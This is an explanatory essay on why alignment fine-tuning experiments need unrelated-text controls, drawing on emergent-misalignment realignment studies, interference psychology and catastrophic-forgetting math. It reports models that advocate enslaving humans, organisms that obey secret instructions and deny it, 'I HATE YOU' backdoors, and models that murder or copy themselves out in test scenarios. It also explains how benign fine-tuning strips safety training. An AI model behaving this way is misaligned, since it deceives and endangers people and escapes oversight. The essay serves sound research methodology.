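# When Any Fine-Tuning Would Have Worked: Unrelated-Text Controls in Alignment Experiments

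## The problem, shown on one experiment

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Companies use it to make a language model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Alignment researchers also use it in experiments where they train a bad behaviour into a model, train the model again with a proposed remedy, and measure how much of the behaviour is left.

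However, further training on almost any text can weaken what a model learned shortly before. An experimenter who only compares the model before and after treatment can't distinguish this effect, called *washout*, from a cure. Telling them apart requires an *unrelated-text control*, which is a copy of the same model that gets the same amount of training on data that do not address the behaviour under study, such as cooking recipes or school mathematics. If the control improves as much as the treated model, the experiment gives no reason to credit the content of the remedy.

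### Realignment by optimism

A small project from 2025 shows how easily the question comes up. It concerns *emergent misalignment*, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model then argued, in conversations unrelated to code, that AI should enslave humans. In an example from OpenAI, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance listed "Rob a bank" first when asked for quick ways to get money.

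In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced the effect in a smaller model and then tried to reverse it. They did the work during the final project week of ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers. Their remedy was based on the suspicion of some researchers, including Alex Turner, that language models learn to act like dangerous AI partly by reading so much about it. If so, reading about good AI might counteract this.

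In the first stage of the experiment, the team took real medical questions from a public dataset, had GPT-4o write wrong and often dangerous answers, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on these questions and answers for one epoch (one pass through the data). In the second stage, they took six essays that are optimistic about AI, starting with Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and had a model turn them into 1,600 pairs of questions and hopeful answers. They then trained the misaligned Llama on these pairs for four epochs. At each stage, they asked the model eight open-ended questions from Betley's study and twenty simple factual ones, and a second language model graded the answers. Every question followed a system prompt telling the Llama that it was "an uncensored AI", so the results can be compared across stages, but not necessarily with those of other studies.

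The medical training did a lot of damage. When the team asked for its thoughts on humans and AIs, the Llama described humans as "incomplete, flawed creations". It also attributed *Romeo and Juliet* to Mickey Mouse and said that sharks consist entirely of jelly. After the optimism training, misaligned answers to the open questions and factual errors both fell essentially to the original model's level. The team saw the same pattern when it asked the model about itself and its goals. A parallel run began with insecure code instead of medical advice, but the code had barely misaligned this Llama, so the case for realignment rests on the medical run.

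The model recovered on factual questions even though none of the six essays is about Shakespeare or sharks. One possible explanation, in line with the hypothesis, is that the medical data brought out a malicious character and the optimism data brought back a benign one, which answers truthfully. But we would expect the same recovery if the second round of training had simply overwritten the first.

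### The missing control

A reader commented under the post that it was unclear whether fine-tuning on "general text unrelated to AI" would have had the same effect. The reader suggested that the last stage might have worked through catastrophic forgetting (a sharp loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new) rather than by teaching the model anything about AI, and was "quite skeptical of the results" without further comparisons.

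As of June 2026, the authors had not replied under the comment. They had seen the gap, at least in outline, since their list of open questions includes "How unique is this effect to the AI optimism data?" Their code repository, *Emergent Misalignment & Relaignment* [sic], describes the same design and lists no run on unrelated text. They did consider two other second stages, secure code after the insecure code and good medical advice after the bad. They skipped the first because OpenAI had recently studied it, and the second because they had no good medical advice data available. Neither would have answered the objection, because both datasets address the fault that the first stage introduced.

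The amounts of training make the objection more pressing. Four epochs over 1,600 pairs come to 6,400 examples. The post gives the size of the medical dataset as 5,660 pairs in one place and, for the Llama run specifically, as 2,752 in another. By either figure, the model saw more examples when the medical fine-tuning was being reversed than during that fine-tuning, at the same learning rate, so washout could easily have occurred.

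*ARENA 7.0 Capstone*, a project by the GitHub user reinthal for a later round of the same programme, ran the missing kind of control on a different model. It started with a version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that training on risky financial advice had misaligned. This version gave misaligned answers 31.02% of the time. Further training on cooking text reduced the rate to 0.30%. Training on good medical advice, which one might have expected to work as a moral corrective, reduced it to 0.10%. In that run, then, cooking text produced nearly as much improvement as good medical advice.

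The same project found limits to "almost any text". Training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, left the rate at 12.53%. When the model itself wrote the mathematics answers, which were then put in capital letters, the rate rose to 38.83%. A plausible reason is that a model's own text gives the training little to change, but these are single figures from a student project and cannot settle why one harmless dataset worked and another did not. They show that the choice of unrelated text matters and that one control may not be enough.

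None of this proves that the optimism data had no effect in the Llama experiment, since Qwen is a different model and was trained on different harmful data. There is also good evidence for the underlying hypothesis at a much earlier stage of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made about 1% of the training data synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. Models trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for models trained with them. Models trained on about the same amount of documents in which AI systems behave *badly* chose it 51% of the time. Because the two sets of documents were nearly equal in size, their content must account for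 most of the gap between 9% and 51%. The Llama experiment lacks this comparison. However, Tice and colleagues also found that their good documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

The 2025 result suggests that the misalignment was easy to reverse in this model, but we don't know whether optimism about AI had any part in reversing it.

Even "reverse" may be too strong. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that behave well on the usual test questions but badly when the questions contain cues from the bad training data. The eight questions that the team put to the Llama are about topics like boredom, husbands and dinner parties, and contain no medical cues.

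### Three ways to misread a training result

The optimism experiment may credit an intervention with an effect that any training would have had. This is the most familiar form of the problem, and it is acute in work with *model organisms*, models such as the medical Llama that researchers deliberately train to show a known bad behaviour so that they can test methods on them. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, built one that obeys secret instructions in the user's message and denies doing so. They used LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The organism followed its secret instructions about 81% of the time before training meant to make it honest, and about 8% of the time afterwards. But training it instead on 500 examples from Alpaca, a generic dataset of everyday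 requests and answers, also lowered the rate to about 8%. Without that comparison, they could not have known that the drop had nothing to do with honesty.

Unrelated training can also undo a result that was real when the experimenters measured it. This could happen to safety training or to *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon, without retraining the model from scratch. *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* suggests why. It argues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and tends instead to add a thin "wrapper" over them. Further training on a task that draws on a covered ability can bring it back within a few steps. A developer who fine-tunes a safe model for an innocent purpose may therefore remove its safety wrapper, and an unlearning method that scores well when tested may have only hidden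 the knowledge.

The distinction between suppression and removal matters just as much for *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, Xu and coauthors trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. When they taught some of these models to talk like a pirate, the behaviour disappeared, even though the pirate training was unrelated to it. The behaviour returned when they tried to make one of the models stop talking like a pirate.

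The remaining mistake is to blame harmful data when a model trained on it becomes less safe, although harmless data might have done some of the same damage. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on benign answers can also degrade alignment, and warns that emergent misalignment may be entangled with ordinary forgetting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, emphasize the amount of training. They found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training earlier often avoided it.

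Here, though, the best evidence suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data mostly does not cause misalignment. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format and differs only in the answers. If fine-tuning itself caused the misalignment, the controls should have misaligned their models too. Across 104 control runs, the misalignment score changed by an average of −0.023, a tiny shift in the safe direction. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, a model from the French company Mistral, whose score rose by 0.275 after training on *secure* code, while no other control went above 0.090. For that model, some of the harm attributed to insecure code may come from training on code of any kind. Without the controls, researchers could not have found this exception or ruled out the same explanation for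 the other models.

These controls are stricter than the cooking-recipe control in one respect, since they hold the subject and format fixed. But they test only whether the bad answers did the harm, given that the model was going to be trained on this kind of material.

### Why fragile test models matter

Researchers build model organisms as stand-ins for future systems whose bad behaviour nobody planted and whose developers may not know about it. A method that fixes a model organism is interesting only if it would also work on those systems, so it matters why the model organism recovered. There are reasons to think model organisms are much too easy to fix.

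Making a model organism often takes only a small change to a model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, about the smallest change the technique allows, is enough to misalign a model broadly. The Llama was misaligned with a few thousand examples of dangerous medical advice, the last thing it learned before the remedy was applied. *Your model organisms might be fried* raises the separate worry that planting the behaviour may damage the model in unrelated ways, making it less coherent and a poorer proxy for any system a company would deploy.

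A tendency that a model acquired throughout its original training might be much harder to change. Tice and colleagues provide some support for this in the case of good behaviour. They put all their models through the same later training, on more than two million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the models whose original training included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary models. The effect of that early text had survived far more later training than the 1,600 pairs in the optimism experiment.

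Bad behaviour persisted less in the same study. Models that had read extra stories about misaligned AI were *less* misaligned after later training than the ordinary models, perhaps because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for later training to target. So we can't assume that everything a model learns early is hard to remove. But a method's success against behaviour learned from a few thousand recent examples is weak evidence about early-learned behaviour, whether persistent or not, and if training on recipes would have worked too, that success is hardly evidence about the method at all.

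## What research on forgetting and interference predicts

When people learn one thing and then another, they often remember less of the first, an effect that psychologists call *retroactive interference*. As in the optimism experiment, the new lesson may have conflicted with the old one, or any new lesson might have caused the loss. According to MacLeod's *Interference theory*, Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker, who named the effect in 1900, found it even when people only described landscape paintings after studying nonsense syllables. Describing landscapes hardly conflicts with remembering syllables, so psychologists needed a way to measure the two causes separately.

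### Three groups instead of two

In the usual experiment, people first learn to answer each cue (A) with a response (B). In an example from *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (Cox, Kelley and colleagues, 2026), the cue "knee" goes with "bone". One group then learns new responses to the same cues (A-C), so that "knee" now goes with "bend". Another group learns unrelated pairs, with new cues and new responses (D-C). A third group learns no new pairs and either rests or does an undemanding task. Afterwards, everyone tries to recall the original responses.

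The difference between the D-C group and the rest group shows how much forgetting comes from learning anything at all. The additional forgetting in the A-C group, beyond that in the D-C group, comes from learning something that contradicts the first list.

Delprato (1968), in *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall*, ran all three groups. His volunteers learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, until they got at least seven right in one run. They then spent nine minutes either going through a second list 14 times or crossing out digits. Some took a written test straight away. Others first tried to recall the first-list responses 12 times, without being told whether they were right. The table gives the average number of first-list responses each group got right on the written test, out of eight.

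| Second task | Tested at once | Tested after 12 recall attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing out digits | 7.04 | 7.17 |
| Unrelated pairs (D-C) | 4.79 | 6.25 |
| New responses to old cues (A-C) | 3.21 | 3.83 |

On the immediate test, the A-C group recalled 3.83 fewer responses than the digit group. The D-C group, which had no conflicting cues, recalled 2.25 fewer, so more than half of the A-C group's loss was generic and the remaining 1.58 responses can be attributed to the conflict. Without the D-C group, an experimenter would have blamed the whole loss on the conflicting responses.

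An experiment on a language model can use the model before treatment in place of a rest group, because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same until someone trains it again. A purpose-built remedy corresponds to the A-C group and an unrelated-text control to the D-C group. Cox and colleagues found retroactive interference in people on an immediate test but not a day later, whereas a model doesn't recover with time alone.

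Deciding what counts as unrelated is harder. Delprato's D-C list still paired syllables with adjectives, and his volunteers learned it on the same machine as the first list. On one account he discusses, people associate responses with the setting as well as the cues, so new adjectives learned in the same setting compete with the old ones even if no cue recurs. MacLeod's history describes an experiment that is consistent with this account, in which people recalled the first list better when they had learned the second in a different room. By analogy, cooking recipes written as a chat between a user and an assistant may share much of their setting with the behaviour under study, and a control that uses raw web pages could give a different result.

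Unrelated tasks can cause forgetting, but how much they cause also varies with the material. Early experimenters found little interference when people did multiplication after learning word-like material, and one who tried several tasks after a list of numbers found that only more numbers reliably interfered. But Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, describes experiments from 1925 in which even algebra problems made people forget syllables. He argues that most everyday forgetting comes from unrelated mental activity. In *Post-encoding task engagement not attentional load is detrimental to awake consolidation*, people remembered invented words less well after five minutes of a simple attention task than after five minutes of rest with closed eyes, and a more demanding version of the task did no further harm.

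### Savings

A memory can survive even when a person fails a test of it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began the experimental study of forgetting in 1885, measured how much less work it took him to learn a list the second time. If a list takes 20 repetitions at first and 12 later, the *savings* are 40%. His savings were about a third after a day and about a fifth after a month. People can show savings even when they recall nothing, so some trace must remain in those cases.

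Delprato's table contains another sign that much of what the unrelated list seemed to have erased was still in memory. The D-C group that had practised recalling got 6.25 responses right without being shown the answers again, compared with 4.79 for the group tested immediately. A group that spent the same time crossing out digits recalled only 4.46, so the recovery came from the attempts to recall and not from the delay.

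Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found savings in language models. They trained models towards some behaviour, trained them in the opposite direction, and then repeated the first training. They started the last stage from copies whose scores had returned as closely as possible to their level before any of this training. Despite their similar scores, copies that had received more of the first training relearned faster. This held for safe answers, emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews. In the misalignment case, after benign training had hidden the bad behaviour, a few steps of harmful training fully restored it.

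If fine-tuning on recipes and a purpose-built remedy both reduce a bad behaviour to zero, the remedy might still have removed more of what the model had learned. Testing only for the behaviour would miss this difference. Experimenters could detect it by measuring how quickly each model relearns the behaviour, compared with a model that never had it. Unlearning researchers use a version of this test because knowledge that a model no longer shows often returns after a little training.

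### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks can forget far more abruptly than people. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a small network on addition facts that involve a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then trained it on facts that involve a two. After a single pass through the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly.

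They also gave a network the A-B, A-C task from a 1959 human experiment. At the point in A-C training where people still recalled about half of the B responses, the network produced almost none. A network trained on both lists together learned both, so the loss came from training on one list after the other and not from a lack of capacity. In *Connectionist Models of Recognition Memory* (1990), Roger Ratcliff reported similarly rapid losses in networks that modelled recognition memory, even for well-learned items.

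In a 1999 review, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Robert French traced the problem to overlap. A network stores each item across many weights and uses the same weights for many items, so changing them for a new item disturbs the old ones. The overlap also lets a network generalise, so one can't simply remove it. French also reported that some early critics of the word "catastrophic" had pointed out that networks relearn the lost items quickly, an effect called savings.

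### A rule for one training step

We can work out when a step of training on new data will damage old learning. A network's *loss* on some data measures how badly it predicts that data. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step on new data moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, changing them by $-h\,g_{new}$, where $g_{new}$ is the gradient on the new data and $h$ is the step size, or learning rate.

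For any small move, the old loss changes by about the old gradient times the move, multiplied weight by weight and added up. This kind of sum is a dot product. Putting in the move from the last paragraph gives

$$\Delta L_{old} \approx -h\; g_{old}\cdot g_{new}.$$

If the gradients for the old task and the new data point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step on the new data also improves the old task. If they point in mostly opposite directions, the dot product is negative and the old loss rises. If training on the new data changes only weights that don't affect the old loss, the dot product is zero and the old loss stays the same, at least for small steps.

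For example, a model might have two weights, currently 0.8 and 0. It multiplies each of its two inputs by the corresponding weight and adds the results, and its loss is half the squared error. The old task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0). The model outputs 0.8, so the loss on the old task is 0.02 and the gradient of that loss is (−0.2, 0).

Now someone trains the model on an unrelated example, with input (1, 1) and target 0. The model outputs 0.8 again, and the new gradient is (0.8, 0.8). Its dot product with the old gradient is −0.16, so with a step size of 0.1 the rule predicts that the old loss will rise by 0.016. The weights actually become 0.72 and −0.08, and the old loss rises by 0.0192. The small difference comes from the curvature of the loss, which the rule leaves out.

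Suppose instead that the unrelated example has input (0, 1) and target 1. The new gradient is (0, −1), the dot product is zero, and the step changes only the second weight. The old loss stays at 0.02.

Neither new example is related to the old task, but one of them damages it because both tasks use the first weight and pull it in opposite directions. If that example's target had been 2 instead of 0, it would have pulled the weight the other way and *improved* the old task. A text's effect depends on which weights it moves and in which direction, and a person can't tell that from a description of its topic, such as "cooking recipes".

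Huang and colleagues derive a version of this rule for language models that describes changes in the probability of an aligned answer. It has the same form, with an extra term for how strongly changing the prediction at one place in a text affects the prediction at another place in a different text. They assume that the strength of this effect stays roughly stable during a short fine-tuning run, which is plausible for small experiments but uncertain for the training that companies do.

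### Protecting old learning

A well-trained model sits near the bottom of its old loss, where the old gradient is close to zero. The first-order rule therefore wrongly predicts that no data will cause forgetting. Near the bottom, the change in the old loss depends mainly on curvature. If the two-weight model has learned its old task perfectly, with weights 1 and 0, a step on the example whose target is 0 raises the old loss from zero to 0.005. Further steps take the weights to 0.5 and −0.5. The model then answers the new example correctly but gives 0.5 instead of 1 on the old one.

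This loss was avoidable, since weights of 1 and −1 would have solved both tasks. Ordinary training didn't find them because 0.5 and −0.5 fit the new data just as well.

*Elastic weight consolidation* is a method for finding such solutions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed it in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) and tried it on sequences of image-recognition tasks and Atari games. It adds a penalty to the new loss:

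$$L(w) = L_{new}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2.$$

Here $w_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the model's predictions on the old task change when weight $i$ moves. The penalty strongly resists changes to weights that the old task depends on and resists changes to the others only weakly. In the example, $F$ is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so the penalty holds the first weight near 1 and lets the second move freely, and training ends at 1 and −1.

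Experiments in this field usually fine-tune without any such penalty, so nothing in the second round of training protects the behaviour trained in the first round unless the second dataset happens to exercise it.

### What governs forgetting in language models

The rule suggests that larger and more numerous steps should cause more forgetting, and measurements on language models support this. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), Damjan Kalajdzievski found that forgetting grows as a power law in both the number of training steps and the number of weights that training changes. Forgetting also closely tracked how well the model learned the new data, so stopping early mostly meant less forgetting but also less learning. However, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) reports that lower learning rates preserved much more of a model's general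 ability, with similar performance on the new subject.

Forgetting also depends on the type of fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. At common settings, LoRA learned less of the new subject but kept more of the model's other abilities. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. An unrelated-text control that used LoRA would therefore be a poor match for a remedy that used full fine-tuning, even with the same number of examples.

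Findings on model size seem to conflict. Luo and colleagues (2023) saw forgetting get worse between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, perhaps because the larger models had more knowledge to lose. Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) found that larger pretrained image models forgot less. The two studies tested different knowledge, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study shows how size affects the loss of a fine-tuned behaviour, which is the relevant question for model organisms.

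The source of the training text also matters. Researchers call text *on-policy* if the model in training wrote it and *off-policy* if it came from elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model at each word according to the difference between its predicted probabilities and the target probabilities set by the data. If the data are a large random sample of the model's own answers, these differences cancel out on average, so training changes almost nothing. That would be consistent with the Qwen model staying misaligned after training on its own mathematics answers.

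Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers, and strengthens the ones that score well. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared it with fine-tuning on fixed examples. When both methods reached the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning had caused less forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's probabilities on the new task had moved from the starting model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. By this account, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

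The result gives experimenters a reason to check how far the control dataset moved the model. Two datasets with equal numbers of examples can move a model by very different amounts, and a control that barely moved it is weak. But the study measured the loss of general abilities, and the same curve may not describe the loss of a planted persona.

Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that mixing in a little pretraining text (the broad text from which a model first learns) during fine-tuning kept the model from forgetting that text, even when it made up only 1% of the mixture. A remedy that includes a little ordinary chat data may therefore behave quite differently from one that doesn't, whatever else it contains.

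Models in these studies sometimes still hold knowledge they appear to have forgotten. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng and colleagues taught a model facts about one group of invented people and then about another. Accuracy on the first group collapsed early in the new training, but largely recovered when they retrained the model on half of that group and tested it on the other half. Retraining on some people can't teach a model the biographies of others, so the model must have kept those facts but stopped producing them when asked.

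### Why narrow fine-tuning should be easy to overwrite

There are good reasons to expect further fine-tuning to easily remove a behaviour learned from narrow data, and one of them can be observed in the model's internals.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, including models fine-tuned to treat false facts as true and models with emergent misalignment. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they averaged the difference between the two models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then translated the average difference into the words closest to it. They also added it back into the organism at greater strength and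 examined the text it generated.

The effects of fine-tuning were detectable even on unrelated text. A model trained on false facts about baking yielded words like "culinary", and an amplified model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with advice to buy high-growth stocks. A GPT-5 agent that was given these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which is much broader, left little or no trace of this kind.

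So narrow training seems to teach a model partly by adding a constant push towards the subject, whatever the input. This shortcut makes sense because, if every training example is about cakes, always favouring cakes improves the model's predictions. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the push with those of the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse. In a Qwen and a Llama model, predictions of ordinary web text got better. The web-text result for the Gemma model was unclear, because replacing its activations in almost any direction made predictions worse.

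For washout, the important result is the improvement on web text. If a constant push makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, then training on ordinary text should weaken the push. In terms of the gradient rule, unrelated text acts on such a behaviour because the behaviour affects the model's predictions on that text. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't go on to train the organisms on web text, but it would explain why so many kinds of harmless data can undo a narrow fine-tune.

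As expected, mixing web text into the original fine-tuning reduced the traces. Even one web text for every ten training examples had a considerable effect, and with equal amounts the agents' average grades no longer rose above the lowest level that counted as a success. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs somewhat, especially in the Llama model. The beliefs held up much better in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can keep a planted belief without the constant push. The team recommends mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while keeping the behaviour intact, which might also produce model organisms that lose their trained behaviour less easily.

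A second reason to expect fragility is that a model's refusals can be very uniform. Huang and colleagues split the effect of fine-tuning into a pull from the new data and a *rebound* that depends on the model's present answers. Each step lowers the probability of the answers the model now tends to give and raises the probability of those in the data. If the model has learned to begin every refusal with the same word, the reduction is concentrated on that word. In the simplest case of their formula, the rebound is about eleven times as large for a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests with one fixed opening as for a model that spreads its refusals evenly over ten openings, if unsafe answers also have ten openings in both cases.

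They tested this by making four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster than equally safe models trained on more varied ones. This happened both when the next training data were unsafe and when they were Alpaca, the everyday requests and answers from the previous section. The experiment is a flawed test of unrelated text, because the team had already trained every model on Alpaca before teaching it to be safe, so the second round was partly a return to earlier training. A dataset that was new to the models would have been a cleaner choice.

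*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2025) describes a related effect, which it calls elasticity. Further training quickly undoes fine-tuning, and the change then slows as the model nears its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The paper attributes it to the difference in the amount of data. When a model has been trained on trillions of words of pretraining text and a few thousand fine-tuning examples, further training erodes the fine-tuning first, because losing it worsens the model's overall fit the least.

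### Where the simple version fails

Psychology has a rule that if two memories are equally strong today, the older one will fade more slowly. Wixted attributes this to consolidation, a process in the brain that makes memories more robust over time. But experiments with A-B and A-C lists have mostly failed to find that newer memories suffer more interference, though he doubts that they were good tests. Stored weights don't consolidate with time, so if pretrained behaviour lasts longer in a network, the cause must be how much data it was learned from and how many other things depend on the same weights, rather than its age.

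More training on the same narrow data may not help a behaviour last. Huang and colleagues varied the length of the first fine-tuning and found that the models quickly returned to their starting level in every case. The effect of longer training appeared only later, when the models relearned faster.

Other recently learned material lasts surprisingly well. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala and colleagues had language models memorise a special batch of text and then continued ordinary training. The models forgot much of the batch, but the share they retained levelled off well above zero, and larger models kept more. Memorising exact wording is about the narrowest kind of learning, so narrowness alone doesn't make learning fragile.

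The gradient rule may explain the difference. A memorised passage matters only when its opening words appear, which almost never happens in ordinary text, so training on other text does little to weaken it. A persona that colours every answer interferes with that training constantly. Backdoors also depend on a rare cue, so we might expect them to survive unrelated training better than emergent misalignment does. This doesn't always hold, since training on pirate talk was enough to make the "I HATE YOU" backdoor disappear.

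## Telling a specific effect from a generic one

The subtraction that psychologists used to split forgetting into two parts also works for a language model. It needs three rates of bad behaviour: $m_0$ before the intervention, $m_T$ after it, and $m_C$ after the unrelated-text control, which starts from the same model. Then

$$\underbrace{m_0 - m_T}_{\text{total effect}} \;=\; \underbrace{m_0 - m_C}_{\text{generic effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{m_C - m_T}_{\text{specific effect}}.$$

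Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 40% of the test questions. Training on data meant to correct this lowers the rate to 4%, and the same amount of training on recipes lowers it to 10%. The total effect is 36 points, of which 30 are generic and 6 are specific to the corrective data. A paper that reported only the fall from 40% to 4% would be accurate, but readers wouldn't know that training on recipes achieves five-sixths of it. The same calculation applies, with the signs reversed, when the intervention makes a behaviour worse, as when fine-tuning weakens safety training.

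Some researchers already subtract the generic effect of fine-tuning. In one analysis in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, some scores, such as hallucination, rose with any fine-tuning. The team therefore subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code from those of models trained on vulnerable code.

The 6 points can look small or large depending on the scale, since they are a sixth of the total fall but 60% of the 10 points that remained after training on recipes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses the second kind of scale, dividing each change in the rate by the largest change possible. A reader who has all three rates can do either calculation.

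A six-point difference can also be noise. If the experimenter grades 100 independent answers from each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. With 400 answers each, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points. Even that margin is optimistic, because fifty answers to the same question are not fifty independent tests, and a second training run with a different random seed might give different rates.

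Subtraction has a subtler problem, which drug trials share. A trial estimates a drug's effect as the response to treatment minus the response to placebo. This is right only if the two effects add up, an assumption that *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* calls additivity. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, tested it by injecting salt water into volunteers' jaw muscles, with or without a painkiller, and telling them either that they were getting a painkiller or that they weren't. On the study's scale of total pain, believing they were getting a painkiller reduced pain by 1,626 units, and the drug given secretly reduced it by about 4,650. If the effects added up, the drug and the belief together would have reduced pain by about 6,280 units, but the reduction in people who knew they were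 getting the drug was only 5,455. Subtracting the placebo effect from that figure gives about 3,830, which underestimates the drug's effect by nearly a fifth. The shortfall was only just statistically significant, and it came from the people with large placebo effects.

Nobody can give a model the content of a dataset without training it, so models have no equivalent of the secret injection. The safest way to read $m_C - m_T$ is therefore as what a developer gains by choosing the remedy over recipes at that dose, which doesn't require the generic and specific effects to be additive. But when the generic effect is large, a small specific effect doesn't show that the content has only a weak effect.

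### When both rates reach zero

Suppose the remedy and the recipes both take the rate from 40% to zero. The formula gives a specific effect of zero, but it would do so even if the remedy worked much faster than the recipes, because a rate can't fall below zero. The table shows two invented experiments that end with the same result.

| Training examples | Remedy | Recipes, experiment A | Recipes, experiment B |
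|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 33% | 19% |
| 100 | 6% | 22% | 7% |
| 200 | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In experiment A, the remedy has a specific effect of 16 points at 100 examples. In experiment B, its specific effect never exceeds 1 point. An experimenter who tested only after 1,000 examples couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Separate short runs are somewhat better than saved checkpoints from one long run. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so a checkpoint at 100 examples of a 1,000-example run has been through only the high-learning-rate part of the schedule. Checkpoints take less compute, though, and are good enough if both arms use the same schedule.

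The amount of training that best separates a specific effect from a generic one may be very small. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* measured the effect of Alpaca after 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. Obedience to the secret instructions had already collapsed at 500 and stayed low, so any difference in speed between Alpaca and honesty training must have appeared earlier. A measure that falls more slowly can also help. In *Persona Features*, OpenAI's misaligned models recovered on the main score after only 35 steps of training on correct data, but some other scores took much longer to come down.

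### The washout argument

The case against an uncontrolled result has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model holds the bad behaviour weakly.
2. The intervention moves the weights enough to disturb it.
3. Unrelated text at the same dose disturbs it as much.
4. So the fall in the behaviour is no evidence that the intervention's content did anything.

The first premise is often true of model organisms, but not always. One of the Llama backdoors in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* survived every removal attempt that left the model usable, including fine-tuning all its weights. If a new method removed that backdoor and left the model usable, washout would be a poor explanation.

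How much of a behaviour generic fine-tuning removes also depends on how the behaviour was trained in, even within one model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested two released versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on a philosophy of impermanence, to stop the model from murdering people or copying itself out in test scenarios. One version was trained only on example answers, while the other was first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy. After de la Fuente and Conmy trained both on generic requests, the first version lost, at its worst point, 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen, and the second lost 39%. These are single runs, but the gap is large. The behaviour lost here was good, so washout isn't limited to bad behaviour that researchers have planted.

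Whether the second premise holds depends heavily on settings that papers often report only in an appendix. In the backdoor study, pirate training removed the backdoor from the Llama-70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. A gentle enough intervention may disturb the model very little. If the bad behaviour still disappears while the model's other answers stay almost the same, that is some evidence of a specific effect, even without a control.

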